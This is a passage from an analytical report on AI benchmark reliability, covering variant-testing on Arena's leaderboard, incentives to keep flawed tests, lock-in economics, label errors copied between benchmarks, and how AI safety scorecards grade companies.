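Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting that noise.

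Small gains can matter because the models' scores are so close together. In Arena's table for 16–22 November 2026, 13 points separated seventh place (1,503) from a tie for eighteenth (1,490), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site advises readers to treat differences within the margin of error as ties, but the table still gives each model a place.

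If every developer tested 27 variants, all their scores would rise by about the same amount and the ranking would stay mostly the same. The ranking changes because developers test different numbers of variants. With 1,000 votes per variant, the expected gain is 22 points for a developer with 27 variants, 17 for one with ten, and zero for one with a single entry.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, proved that a developer can benefit in a similar way without secrecy. If it publicly enters several copies of a model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first, each copy gives it another chance of a lucky score. The proof assumes that people vote exactly according to Arena's statistical model, so the advantage comes only from the limited number of votes. Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models. If the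 votes contradict that order, the models concerned would all receive the lowest of their scores, which removes the benefit of a lucky copy.

### When the variants really differ

Real variants are not identical. Developers often finish with several versions of a model, each better at different tasks. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, their measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best of 27 is on average twice that above the mean. The share of this lead that reflects a real difference is

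τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With 3,000 votes per variant, the sampling error σ is 6.3 points. If the spread in the variants' true skill, τ, is also 6.3 points, the winner leads the average variant by about 18 points, half of it real and half luck. If τ is 20, the lead is about 42 points, of which 38 are real and 4 are luck. Testing different variants therefore raises the published score more than testing identical ones does, but luck accounts for a smaller share of the gain.

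This supports Arena's argument that private testing helps developers find their best models. But a "real" difference here means only that Arena's voters prefer one variant to another. Meta's customised Llama 4 may well have deserved its votes. Its rating was misleading because readers took it as a guide to the model Meta released publicly.

### What Arena changed

Arena adopted some of the study's recommendations and rejected others. The table compares the recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

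| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena sends results for unreleased variants privately to the developer |
| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, with no fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
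| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

A developer can still withdraw a variant before the test ends. But if it releases a model early through Arena, it must confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release to the public. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule addresses the kind of confusion Llama 4 caused.

Arena has also changed how it handles votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, so frequent appearances distort the ratings less, though they still give a developer more data. Arena also limits repeated requests, ignores votes from conversations in which a user tried to find out a model's name, and, since September 2025, filters out people with abnormal voting patterns.

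On 18 September 2025 Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the developer had tested it anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has "enough" new votes, but the rules don't give a number. In its reply to the study, Arena had proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes and would have applied the label only when a developer tested more than ten models at once.

If Arena combines new votes with the old ones, an advantage gained by luck shrinks only gradually. A variant that gained 13 points by luck on 3,000 votes would still have about 8 of them after 2,000 new votes, and about 1 after 30,000. Discarding the old votes would remove the whole advantage at once.

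### Why a company might want the flaw to stay

A company can spend money on making its model more capable or on exploiting features of the test. To exploit the test, it might help the model memorise solutions, teach it the number format that a faulty grader accepts, or produce more variants to choose from. Repairing the test removes the advantage gained from its flaws, while a more capable model still earns a higher score. A company that owes its rank to exploiting those flaws therefore has a reason to oppose the repair, or to keep quiet if it finds the flaw first.

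Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula that makes this more precise. They write the score of system i as

s_i = q_i + ξ_i + ε_i / B,

where q_i is the system's true quality, ξ_i is any predictable gap between its score and its quality, ε_i is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity. Gaming raises ξ_i. Suppose that a flaw adds three points to one company's score and one point to everyone else's. Repairing it lowers all the scores, but the first company also loses two points relative to its rivals, which could cost it several places.

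If someone repaired the test, the company would lose the future benefit of a higher rank. The money it spent on gaming is gone either way. For a single model, that benefit may last only a few months, because companies replace their models quickly. But a method such as testing dozens of variants works again with each new model, so the company has a longer-lasting interest in keeping the rule that allows it.

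Rivals have the opposite interest, but they may not know what they are losing. Cohere's researchers did not learn that other developers were testing many variants until they asked Arena about their own model. They then published the criticism and called for a repair. This fits the argument, since Cohere believed the rules put it at a disadvantage.

A flaw can also last when nobody opposes fixing it. Esposito and Zhang argue that a benchmark's maker receives only part of the value of making it accurate, because buyers, researchers and governments benefit without paying. The maker therefore spends less on accuracy than would be best for everyone, and a known error may remain because nobody able to fix it gains enough from doing so.

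### Evidence of resistance

*The Leaderboard Illusion* documents companies' use of private testing, but it contains no direct evidence that they resisted changes to protect it, such as a message asking a leaderboard not to change a rule. LeCun's remark is an insider's admission that Meta's team gamed benchmarks, but it isn't evidence about whether Meta opposed repairs. Companies would probably ask leaderboards in private not to change rules, so the lack of public evidence is a weak reason to think that they never do.

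Much of the case rests on inference. In his blog post *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter accepts that SWE-bench Verified fixed real problems in the original benchmark, but suspects that OpenAI chose the fixes that best suited its own models. He gives no evidence about how OpenAI chose them. OpenAI later published evidence against Verified, which counts somewhat against his suspicion, although by then high scores had made the benchmark less useful to the company. It is also unclear why Anthropic kept reporting Verified scores after OpenAI's audit. It may have had a stake in the old test, or it may just have wanted to compare new models with older ones.

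Arena, which runs the leaderboard, has publicly refused to limit private testing, and its commercial interest is hard to separate from its stated reasons. It sells evaluations to AI laboratories, and The Next Web reports that customers pay by usage. A limit on variants could reduce that income if it applied to paid tests. But Arena defended unlimited testing several months before it began selling evaluations, so these sales cannot explain its original position, though they could make it harder to change. LMArena's *New Product*, which announced the service, promised that the company would evaluate all models by the same method, with no preferential treatment.

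### When leaders want a harder test

A company with a truly better system may want a flawed test repaired or replaced. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a task separates the best systems most clearly when it is close to the limit of what they can do, because all of them pass much easier tasks and fail much harder ones. A company in the lead therefore gains from new tasks near that limit, which may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic moved to harder coding tests in 2026.

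Arena made a repair of this kind on 30 September 2026. One of its scores for AI agents, Steerability, had measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose that in 100 turns, model A makes ten mistakes and fixes eight, while model B makes two and fixes one. The old score would be 80% for A and 50% for B, although B made fewer mistakes. Arena now judges every turn it can, so models also get credit for avoiding mistakes. It said that the newest leading models needed fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage, so their developers had good reason to welcome the change.

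But a harder test doesn't always help the leader. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, includes only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any new model of equal ability. In an extreme case, two models might each solve half of all possible tasks, but a test built only from tasks that the first solves and the second fails would score them 100% and 0%. A company whose model was used to select the questions could reasonably object to the new test even if the company had never gamed the old one.

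A leading developer's attitude to fixing a test should therefore depend on where its lead comes from. An accurate test will confirm a lead that comes from a better model, but expose one that comes from memorised answers or lucky variants. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of lead a developer has, because a developer that tests 27 variants sees all the scores while the public sees only one.

A company can support a new test without supporting a repair of the old one. It can promote a harder benchmark on which it leads and leave its inflated score on the old leaderboard, where buyers may still find it.

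## Lock-in through comparability, copied data and written rules

A flawed test can stay in use even if no company benefits from its flaws. When each company reports a test because the others do, they may all prefer a better one and still keep the old one. Economists call this lock-in, which means that users stay with a worse option because anyone who switched alone would be worse off.

### The keyboard that stayed

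The classic example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history the economist Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The printer Christopher Sholes, who applied for a patent on his typewriter in 1867, rearranged the keys to stop its metal type bars from jamming. By the mid-1890s rival machines had solved that problem in other ways. Some used a more sensible layout, with ten letters in the main row that could spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY's early lead was small, since the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival designs began offering QWERTY too.

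David's explanation is touch typing, which began on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout. Each QWERTY machine sold gave typists more reason to learn the layout, which made QWERTY machines a better purchase for the next office. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David calls these conditions technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and quasi-irreversibility of investment.

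AI benchmarks meet all three conditions to some degree. A score of 80% means little until readers can compare it with other models' scores on the same test. Each laboratory that reports a score adds another comparison, making the test more useful to the next laboratory. Some of the investment is also hard to reverse. Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can't run it on a new test, so they can only compare it with its successors using its old scores.

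In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Chance events can lock such a market into a technology that may not be the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily move the market away from it. Economists call a process path-dependent when early events influence its outcome.

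Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three, and after a second red it is three in four. The early draws are random, but they largely decide the final mix. In this simple version the mix can settle at any ratio, so two benchmarks could share a field indefinitely. With stronger feedback, one colour fills almost the whole urn.

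Pierson, a political scientist, extends the argument from technologies to institutions such as laws and public policies. Setting up an institution takes a large investment, people learn to work with it, they benefit from following the same rules as others, and they try to back the arrangement they expect to win. Pierson argues that escape is often harder in politics than in markets, where a firm with a bad product loses customers to a rival. Few institutions have a rival that could replace them, politicians rarely look far ahead, and the procedures for changing rules usually favour the status quo.

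### Habit, good sense and lock-in

A benchmark can last without being locked in. Suppose all the other laboratories promised to move to a better test next month. A locked-in laboratory would move too, because it had kept the old test only because the others used it. A laboratory that kept the old test out of habit might not look at the new one. A third laboratory might have compared the two and found the old test good enough for its purpose, and would then be right to stay.

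David rejected habit as the explanation for QWERTY because typewriter makers and buyers were free to choose and had reasons for their choices. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis add that many lasting choices do no harm. A factory may run on the same power system for decades because its owners foresaw the consequences and chose well. Other choices turn out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis count path dependence as a failure only if people knew, or could have found out, that a feasible alternative was better and still did not take it.

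The original SWE-bench was at worst an honest mistake if its makers could not have foreseen which tests would prove unfair. SWE-bench Verified is a better candidate for lock-in after February 2026, when OpenAI published its evidence against the benchmark, but calling it lock-in also requires showing that a better benchmark was available.

### A reporting game

A simple game shows how laboratories can get stuck using the worse of two tests. Many laboratories each report scores on one of two coding tests. To a laboratory, a test is worth its quality plus 3 times the share of laboratories that report it. The old test has a quality of 1 and the new one a quality of 2.

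| Share of laboratories on the new test | Value of reporting the old test | Value of reporting the new test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| One third | 3 | 3 |
| Half | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| All | 1 | 5 |

If every laboratory reports the old test, each gets a benefit of 4. A laboratory that switches to a new test alone gets 2, so none switches, although each would get 5 if they all switched together. The online notes *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describe this kind of outcome as a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing alone, but not Pareto-efficient, because a joint change would leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

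Once more than a third of the laboratories have moved, the new test is worth more to each of the others, and the change sustains itself. If k is the weight on comparability (3 in the example), the share needed is

1/2 − (quality of new test − quality of old test) / 2k.

Publishing an error lowers the quality of the old test. If it falls from 1 to 0, the share of laboratories that must move before the others gain by moving drops from a third to a sixth. But a laboratory that moves alone still gets 2 instead of 3, so all the laboratories can know about the error and still not move. A laboratory would gain by moving alone only if the old test's quality fell below −1, meaning the test itself did harm.

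The trap is weaker when there are few laboratories. With three equal laboratories, the first to switch is a third of the field, so it gets 3 instead of 4. The second then gets 4 by switching and 3 by staying, so it switches, and so does the third. The first laboratory loses a point for a while but ends up with 5, so it has good reason to switch first if it can foresee this. A handful of companies develop the leading AI models, so this version may describe their launch tables better than the version with many laboratories. Academic research, with thousands of small groups, is closer to the original game.

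### The case that lock-in is rare

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that such traps are possible in theory but doubt that they last. They argue that an avoidable loss can persist only if someone knows about the better option and fails to profit from it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B's payoff grows faster as others join. People who consider only their immediate payoff all choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could pay people to adopt it early and recover the money from later adopters. They calculate that with 100 adopters, B's owner could spend up to 2,090 on such payments and A's owner only 1,450.

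They also dispute the historical cases, including David's evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but this head start did not protect it. Its rival VHS arrived in 1977 with longer recording times and was outselling it within months. In *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013), Liebowitz and Margolis recall that lock-in theory soon featured in competition cases, most famously the one against Microsoft, and that they had challenged the evidence for it. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who tested whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product over time and found no case in which they did.

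The history of railway gauges gives some support to both sides. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that connecting lines save money by using the same gauge, or distance between the rails, so a railway rarely changes its gauge unless its neighbours do. Klein (2010), in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's book on the subject. According to the reviewer, Puffert's history refutes the idea that the people choosing gauges had perfect foresight, but also suggests that they understood the feedback and tried to use it to lock in their preferred gauge.

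Pierson's main reply is that the market remedy needs an owner who can collect the gains, and nobody can patent an institution. Many AI benchmarks have the same problem, because university researchers who write a better test usually give it away and cannot pay laboratories to report scores on it. But a company that tests models itself can solve the problem without owning the test. When Artificial Analysis adds a new test to an index, it runs the ranked models on it, so readers can compare their scores before any laboratory reports its own. Its subscription income gives it a reason to pay for this.

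### Reporting both tests

AI laboratories can also escape lock-in in a way typists could not, by reporting the old and new tests side by side. In the game, a laboratory that adds the new test keeps the 4 points from the old one and gains up to 2 more, minus the cost of running the second test. Anthropic reported scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro when it launched Claude Fable 5. The extra cost matters little to a company of that size, but it may matter to a university group that already struggles to pay for computing.

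Reporting a new test alongside the old one helps the new test get started but doesn't remove the old one. Even when every laboratory reports both, old test scores can still be compared across all of them, and the first laboratory to drop the old test may look as if it is hiding a bad score. A flawed test could therefore stay in launch tables for some time after a better one is added.

### Sixty benchmarks and a quick exit

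A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Laboratories learn little about their standing from such a test, so if they keep reporting it, comparability may be the reason. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and considered only those that appeared in at least five reports. They added others, some from highly cited papers and some to fill gaps.

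Each benchmark's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, the threshold for high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how test size is measured. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 80% on a test with 500 tasks and the fifth-best scores 77%. Counting the tasks as √500, or about 22, gives a saturation index of 0.94, which the researchers class as very high. Counting all 500 gives 0.26, which they class as low. When they used the full count across their sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five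 classes, although their order stayed roughly the same. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore uncertain. The finding that saturation rises with age is also uncertain, because the difference between old and new benchmarks was not statistically significant on its own.

The researchers set out to choose benchmarks in active use, and 40 of the 60 had documented quality problems, such as contamination, wrong answers or unstable scoring. Lock-in could explain why people kept using flawed benchmarks, but so could a reasonable judgement that the problems were minor. The benchmarks with documented problems were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9 for the rest, so critics had had more time to find faults in them.

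Akhtar and colleagues found practically no relation between a benchmark's saturation and how often it appeared in laboratories' reports (a correlation of 0.05). If laboratories dropped tests that no longer separated the leading models, saturated benchmarks should have appeared less often. This is only weak evidence that laboratories hold on to saturated tests, because most of a benchmark's mentions could date from before it became saturated. The study also required benchmarks to appear in at least five reports, which excluded the strongest potential evidence against lock-in, tests that laboratories tried once or twice and then abandoned.

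OpenAI and Anthropic quickly dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, which is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in, at least among the largest developers. Anthropic was slower to drop SWE-Bench Verified, which looks more like lock-in. But Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, was faulty too, so it is not clear that Anthropic had a better test to move to. David acknowledged this kind of difficulty in a later reply to critics: to judge how much path dependence matters, economists have to work out what would have happened otherwise.

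The evidence for lock-in is better in academic research, though it comes mainly from the few language researchers at Waterloo who felt pressure from reviewers. A small group cannot change what reviewers expect by being the first to abandon a flawed benchmark.

### The test or the practice of ranking

No coding test has remained the standard for long since 2023. But each time developers and index makers switched to a new one, people still summed up a model's programming ability in one number and ranked models by it.

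Pierson argues that path dependence is often strongest in a set of institutions that support one another, rather than in any single institution. Ranking by benchmark resembles such a set because launch tables, leaderboards, composite indexes and news reports all use scores. A company that stopped publishing scores would lose attention in several places at once, and would lose much more than a company that replaced one test with another.

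Some errors can survive a change of benchmark, because replacing a benchmark removes the old answer key but not the faults that come from the way people build benchmarks. In both Verified and Pro, for example, tests written for repairs to existing programs rejected correct work. The quick replacement of benchmarks is therefore not good evidence that the field corrects its errors.

The practice of ranking may also last because it works well enough, at least for narrowing down a long list of models. To show that the practice itself is locked in, critics would have to identify a better way of choosing models that people would use if others did too.

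### Wrong answers that spread

Errors in one benchmark can also carry over into later ones. Writing and checking new questions is expensive, so researchers often build a benchmark from an older one. A translated version that reuses the original answer key, for example, also reproduces its errors. Six of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied are versions of MMLU: the original, a harder version, a rechecked one and three that cover other languages.

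Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. Item response theory is a statistical method from the study of human exams. It uses the record of who got which question right to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question. In the version that Land and Bikel used, the chance that a model with ability θ matches the answer key is

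P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The question's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A very weak model matches the answer key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

On a sound question, d is close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models tend to find the true answer and disagree with the key, so d is close to 0. If weak models match the key 40% of the time and strong ones 5%, for example, a curve that ends at 0 fits the pattern well, unlike one that ends at 1. Land and Bikel fitted both curves to each question and flagged the question if the curve ending at 0 fitted better. They left out questions that all the ordinary models had answered the same way, and flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164.

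To check the method, Land and Bikel had another AI model, GPT-5.4, judge the labels after reading arguments for and against them. They also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand. Excluding matters of taste, GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong. It judged 81% of all flagged items to be wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of unflagged items. These percentages are probably less reliable than they look, because GPT-5.4 may share mistakes with the models whose answers made the labels look suspicious. The method can also wrongly flag a hard question if strong models all give the same plausible wrong answer, which may explain the six questions it flagged in GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions.

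Some of the errors came from earlier benchmarks. One question describes a hawk that drops its prey from 180 metres and asks how far the prey travels along its curved path to the ground. The original, in a collection of science problems called SciBench, has the right answer, 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned it into a multiple-choice question with ten options, using a language model to write the wrong ones, and its answer key wrongly lists 198.7. JudgeBench, which tests whether AI judges can pick the better of two answers, took both the question and the key from MMLU-Pro. It pairs an answer of 198.7 with one of 202.7 and rewards a judge for choosing 198.7, although both are wrong.

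Copying can also make an error harder to repair. A GSM8K problem asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The right answer is 240, but the answer key has 150. A multiple-choice version of GSM8K keeps 150 as the correct option and takes the other options from models' wrong answers, so 240 is not among the choices. Repairing the copy therefore requires writing a new option, as well as changing the solution and its final number in the original.

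Correcting the original data does not automatically correct the copies. If the maintainers of each copy have a 50% chance of adopting a correction from the version they copied, the correction has a 25% chance of reaching a copy of a copy. Adopting a correction also makes new scores harder to compare with published ones, which is the same problem that keeps laboratories using an old test.

The errors may also get into AI models. Reward models score the answers of other models, often to guide their training, and they learn from pairs of answers labelled better and worse. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the flagged labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs from public datasets, which may contain the same mistakes, but the set of pairs they used is not public. Tuning the model to the benchmark could also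 explain the high agreement. The model ranks high on one of the benchmarks, RewardBench 2, so correcting the labels could lower its rank.

Copying explains only some of the wrong labels. The most common cause Land and Bikel found was a benchmark's own labelling rules. In the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, the method flagged 32% of the items. Under that section's rule, a very short answer ranks above a detailed one with a planted mistake. When a user asks how to make escargot, for example, a one-sentence summary is labelled better than a full recipe with measurements.

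### Tests written into rules

A written rule can keep a test in use after people have stopped trusting the test. The strength of this effect depends on whether the rule names the test and on who can change the rule.

AI companies can change their own safety frameworks, which describe what would make them take extra precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its thresholds on what a model can do. A model reaches one threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. No benchmark score defines that threshold, so OpenAI can stop using a faulty test such as SWE-bench without rewriting the threshold. The same freedom would let a company replace a sound test that was about to trigger expensive precautions.

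Contracts are harder to change because both sides have to agree. Suppose a ministry buys an AI coding system under a contract that requires a score of at least 75% on SWE-bench Verified. If the test proves faulty, a supplier whose model scores 80% has little reason to accept a harder one. Lenders and borrowers with contracts tied to LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, faced this problem on a far larger scale. A contract could instead refer to a suitable current benchmark, but the two sides might disagree about which one is suitable. It is unclear how many public buyers name a particular AI test in their contracts, so this may be a small problem or a growing one.

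Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The assessment can draw on "indicators and benchmarks", but the Act, which Akhtar and colleagues cite, does not name a test. The article has only one fixed number: the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold also has a known weakness, because better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less computing.

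The European Commission can change that threshold, and add benchmarks, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects, normally within three months. This takes longer than it takes a company to drop a test, but is much quicker than amending the Act. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but again does not specify any.

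A test could still become entrenched through the way officials apply the Act. If the first companies under review submit results on the same few benchmarks, officials will learn to interpret those results and build their procedures around them. Later companies will then find it safer to submit results on the same benchmarks, for the reasons Pierson gives for why institutions persist. Changing the Act's wording would not undo this, because the Act never named the tests.

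## Safety scorecards and the problem of having no answer key

Anyone can check an answer in an arithmetic benchmark by doing the sum, but there is no list of correct grades for checking whether a company deserved a B− or a C+ for safety. Critics can therefore prove only some of the errors a safety scorecard may contain.

### How the four main scorecards reach a grade

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in July 2026. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very advanced AI under control), governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud,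 DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their own fields. For each domain, each reviewer read the evidence, decided how much each indicator should count, and gave every company a grade from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential. The table shows the results alongside those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

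| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) |

SaferAI rates only safety frameworks, the companies' own rules on when to take extra precautions. It uses 65 criteria (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025), and a framework scores 0% on any criterion the framework does not mention. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the process. Two SaferAI researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI publishes its reason for every score.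 Among twelve companies, Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI updated its ratings site in July 2026, but these scores predate Anthropic's new framework, issued in February.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a research centre at Stanford University, grades companies only on disclosure. Its researchers award a point for each of 100 items that a company discloses adequately. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, includes an item on whether the company names its web crawler and explains how websites can opt out. Anthropic scored zero on the next item, about the use of customers' data in training. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, but the researchers had changed some of the items, so companies had not necessarily become that much more secretive. In the 2025 edition, IBM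 scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch alone and had no funding or affiliation when he launched it. He listed actions that AI companies should take for safety and judged how far each company had taken them. The site was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it is now mainly a record of companies' safety efforts at that time.

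### What counts as an error

A scorecard can state a false fact, such as that a company has no whistleblowing policy when it has published one. Outsiders can prove this kind of error by producing the policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains two small errors that don't affect the ranking. Its table gives OpenAI a C for a score of 2.28, but its results section gives the same score a C+. The report also says it covers "eight companies" and then lists nine, though the index's web page correctly says nine.

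Facts that were true when the graders recorded them can also be out of date by the time someone reads them. SaferAI's twelve-company assessment describes a version of Anthropic's framework that Anthropic has since replaced. The December 2025 index notes that it missed new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Using old evidence is honest if the cut-off date is stated, but news reports and buyers may repeat the grade without the date.

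Weights are harder to fault, because no fact settles whether protection for whistleblowers should count for more than tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. A critic can prove that different weights would change the ranking, but not that the graders chose wrongly. The same is true of some criteria. When AI Lab Watch launched, one reader objected that its deployment category seemed to mark companies down for releasing their models openly, which he did not think was clearly bad. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for endorsing a statement, organised by the institute itself, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company can reasonably say that declining to sign it is a policy disagreement and not a lapse in safety.

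The most serious problem is that graders often have to judge a company's documents instead of its conduct. The grade lacks construct validity if readers take it as a measure of how safely the company behaves. Critics can sometimes prove that a company's conduct differs from its documents. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Graders still have to judge how many points to deduct for that. For most practices, outsiders cannot compare documents with conduct at all, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

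### How much the weights matter

Suppose that a scorecard grades two companies in three domains. Company A scores 4, 2 and 2, and company B scores 2, 3 and 3. If the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, A wins by 3.0 to 2.5. If they are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, B wins by 2.8 to 2.4. With a weight of w on the domain where A is strong, and the rest split evenly between the other two, the scores are

A = 2 + 2w and B = 3 − w,

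so A is ahead whenever w is more than a third. Equal weights, which sound like the neutral choice, give an exact tie at 2.67.

Changing the weights can reorder two companies only if each is better than the other at something. In the 2026 index, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. OpenAI's unrounded score for risk assessment is slightly higher than Anthropic's, so a scorecard that gave that domain almost all the weight could rank OpenAI first. Apart from that, no reasonable choice of domain weights would change the order of the top four.

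The order is more fragile lower down. xAI's grades match or beat Z.ai's in every domain except current harms, where xAI has an F and Z.ai a C−. Reviewers gave xAI the F after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. A scorecard that graded only policies and tests could therefore rank xAI above Z.ai. Most readers would probably consider that scorecard worse, which is a good reason to include harms but doesn't prove how much weight they should have.

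The six domains count equally toward a company's overall score, but each reviewer privately decides how to weight the indicators within a domain, so outsiders cannot tell how much any one indicator counted. The current harms domain has nine indicators, including AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark with the faulty "bird" prompt. If a reviewer weighted all nine equally, AIR-Bench would make up 1/54 of the overall score, and going from an F to an A on it would add only 0.07 points. If a reviewer relied mainly on benchmark results, AIR-Bench's errors would matter several times as much.

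### Letters, near ties and reviewers

How the institute converts scores into letter grades affects the headlines more than most of the evidence does. In both editions the grades appear to be rounded down, so a company needs at least 2.3 for a C+. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. If the institute rounded the same scores to the nearest letter, Anthropic's 2.66 would earn a B−, OpenAI would keep its C+, and only Mistral would fail. eWeek's headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), would then be false. Neither rule is an error, and the order of the companies is the same under both.

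Some ranks also depend on very small differences in score. In December 2025, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta then rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, though Meta's score rose by only 0.22. In the 2026 table, Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade by a single step, such as from C to C+, its overall score rises by 0.3 / (5 × 6), or 0.01. Because the individual grades are confidential, nobody outside the institute can calculate how far the reviewers disagreed or put a margin of error on the ranks.

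Confidentiality also has a benefit, because an academic who may want a company's cooperation or research funding can grade it more freely if the company won't see who gave which grade. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming reviewers, though with so few reviewers, a company might guess who was harshest.

### Changes of method between editions

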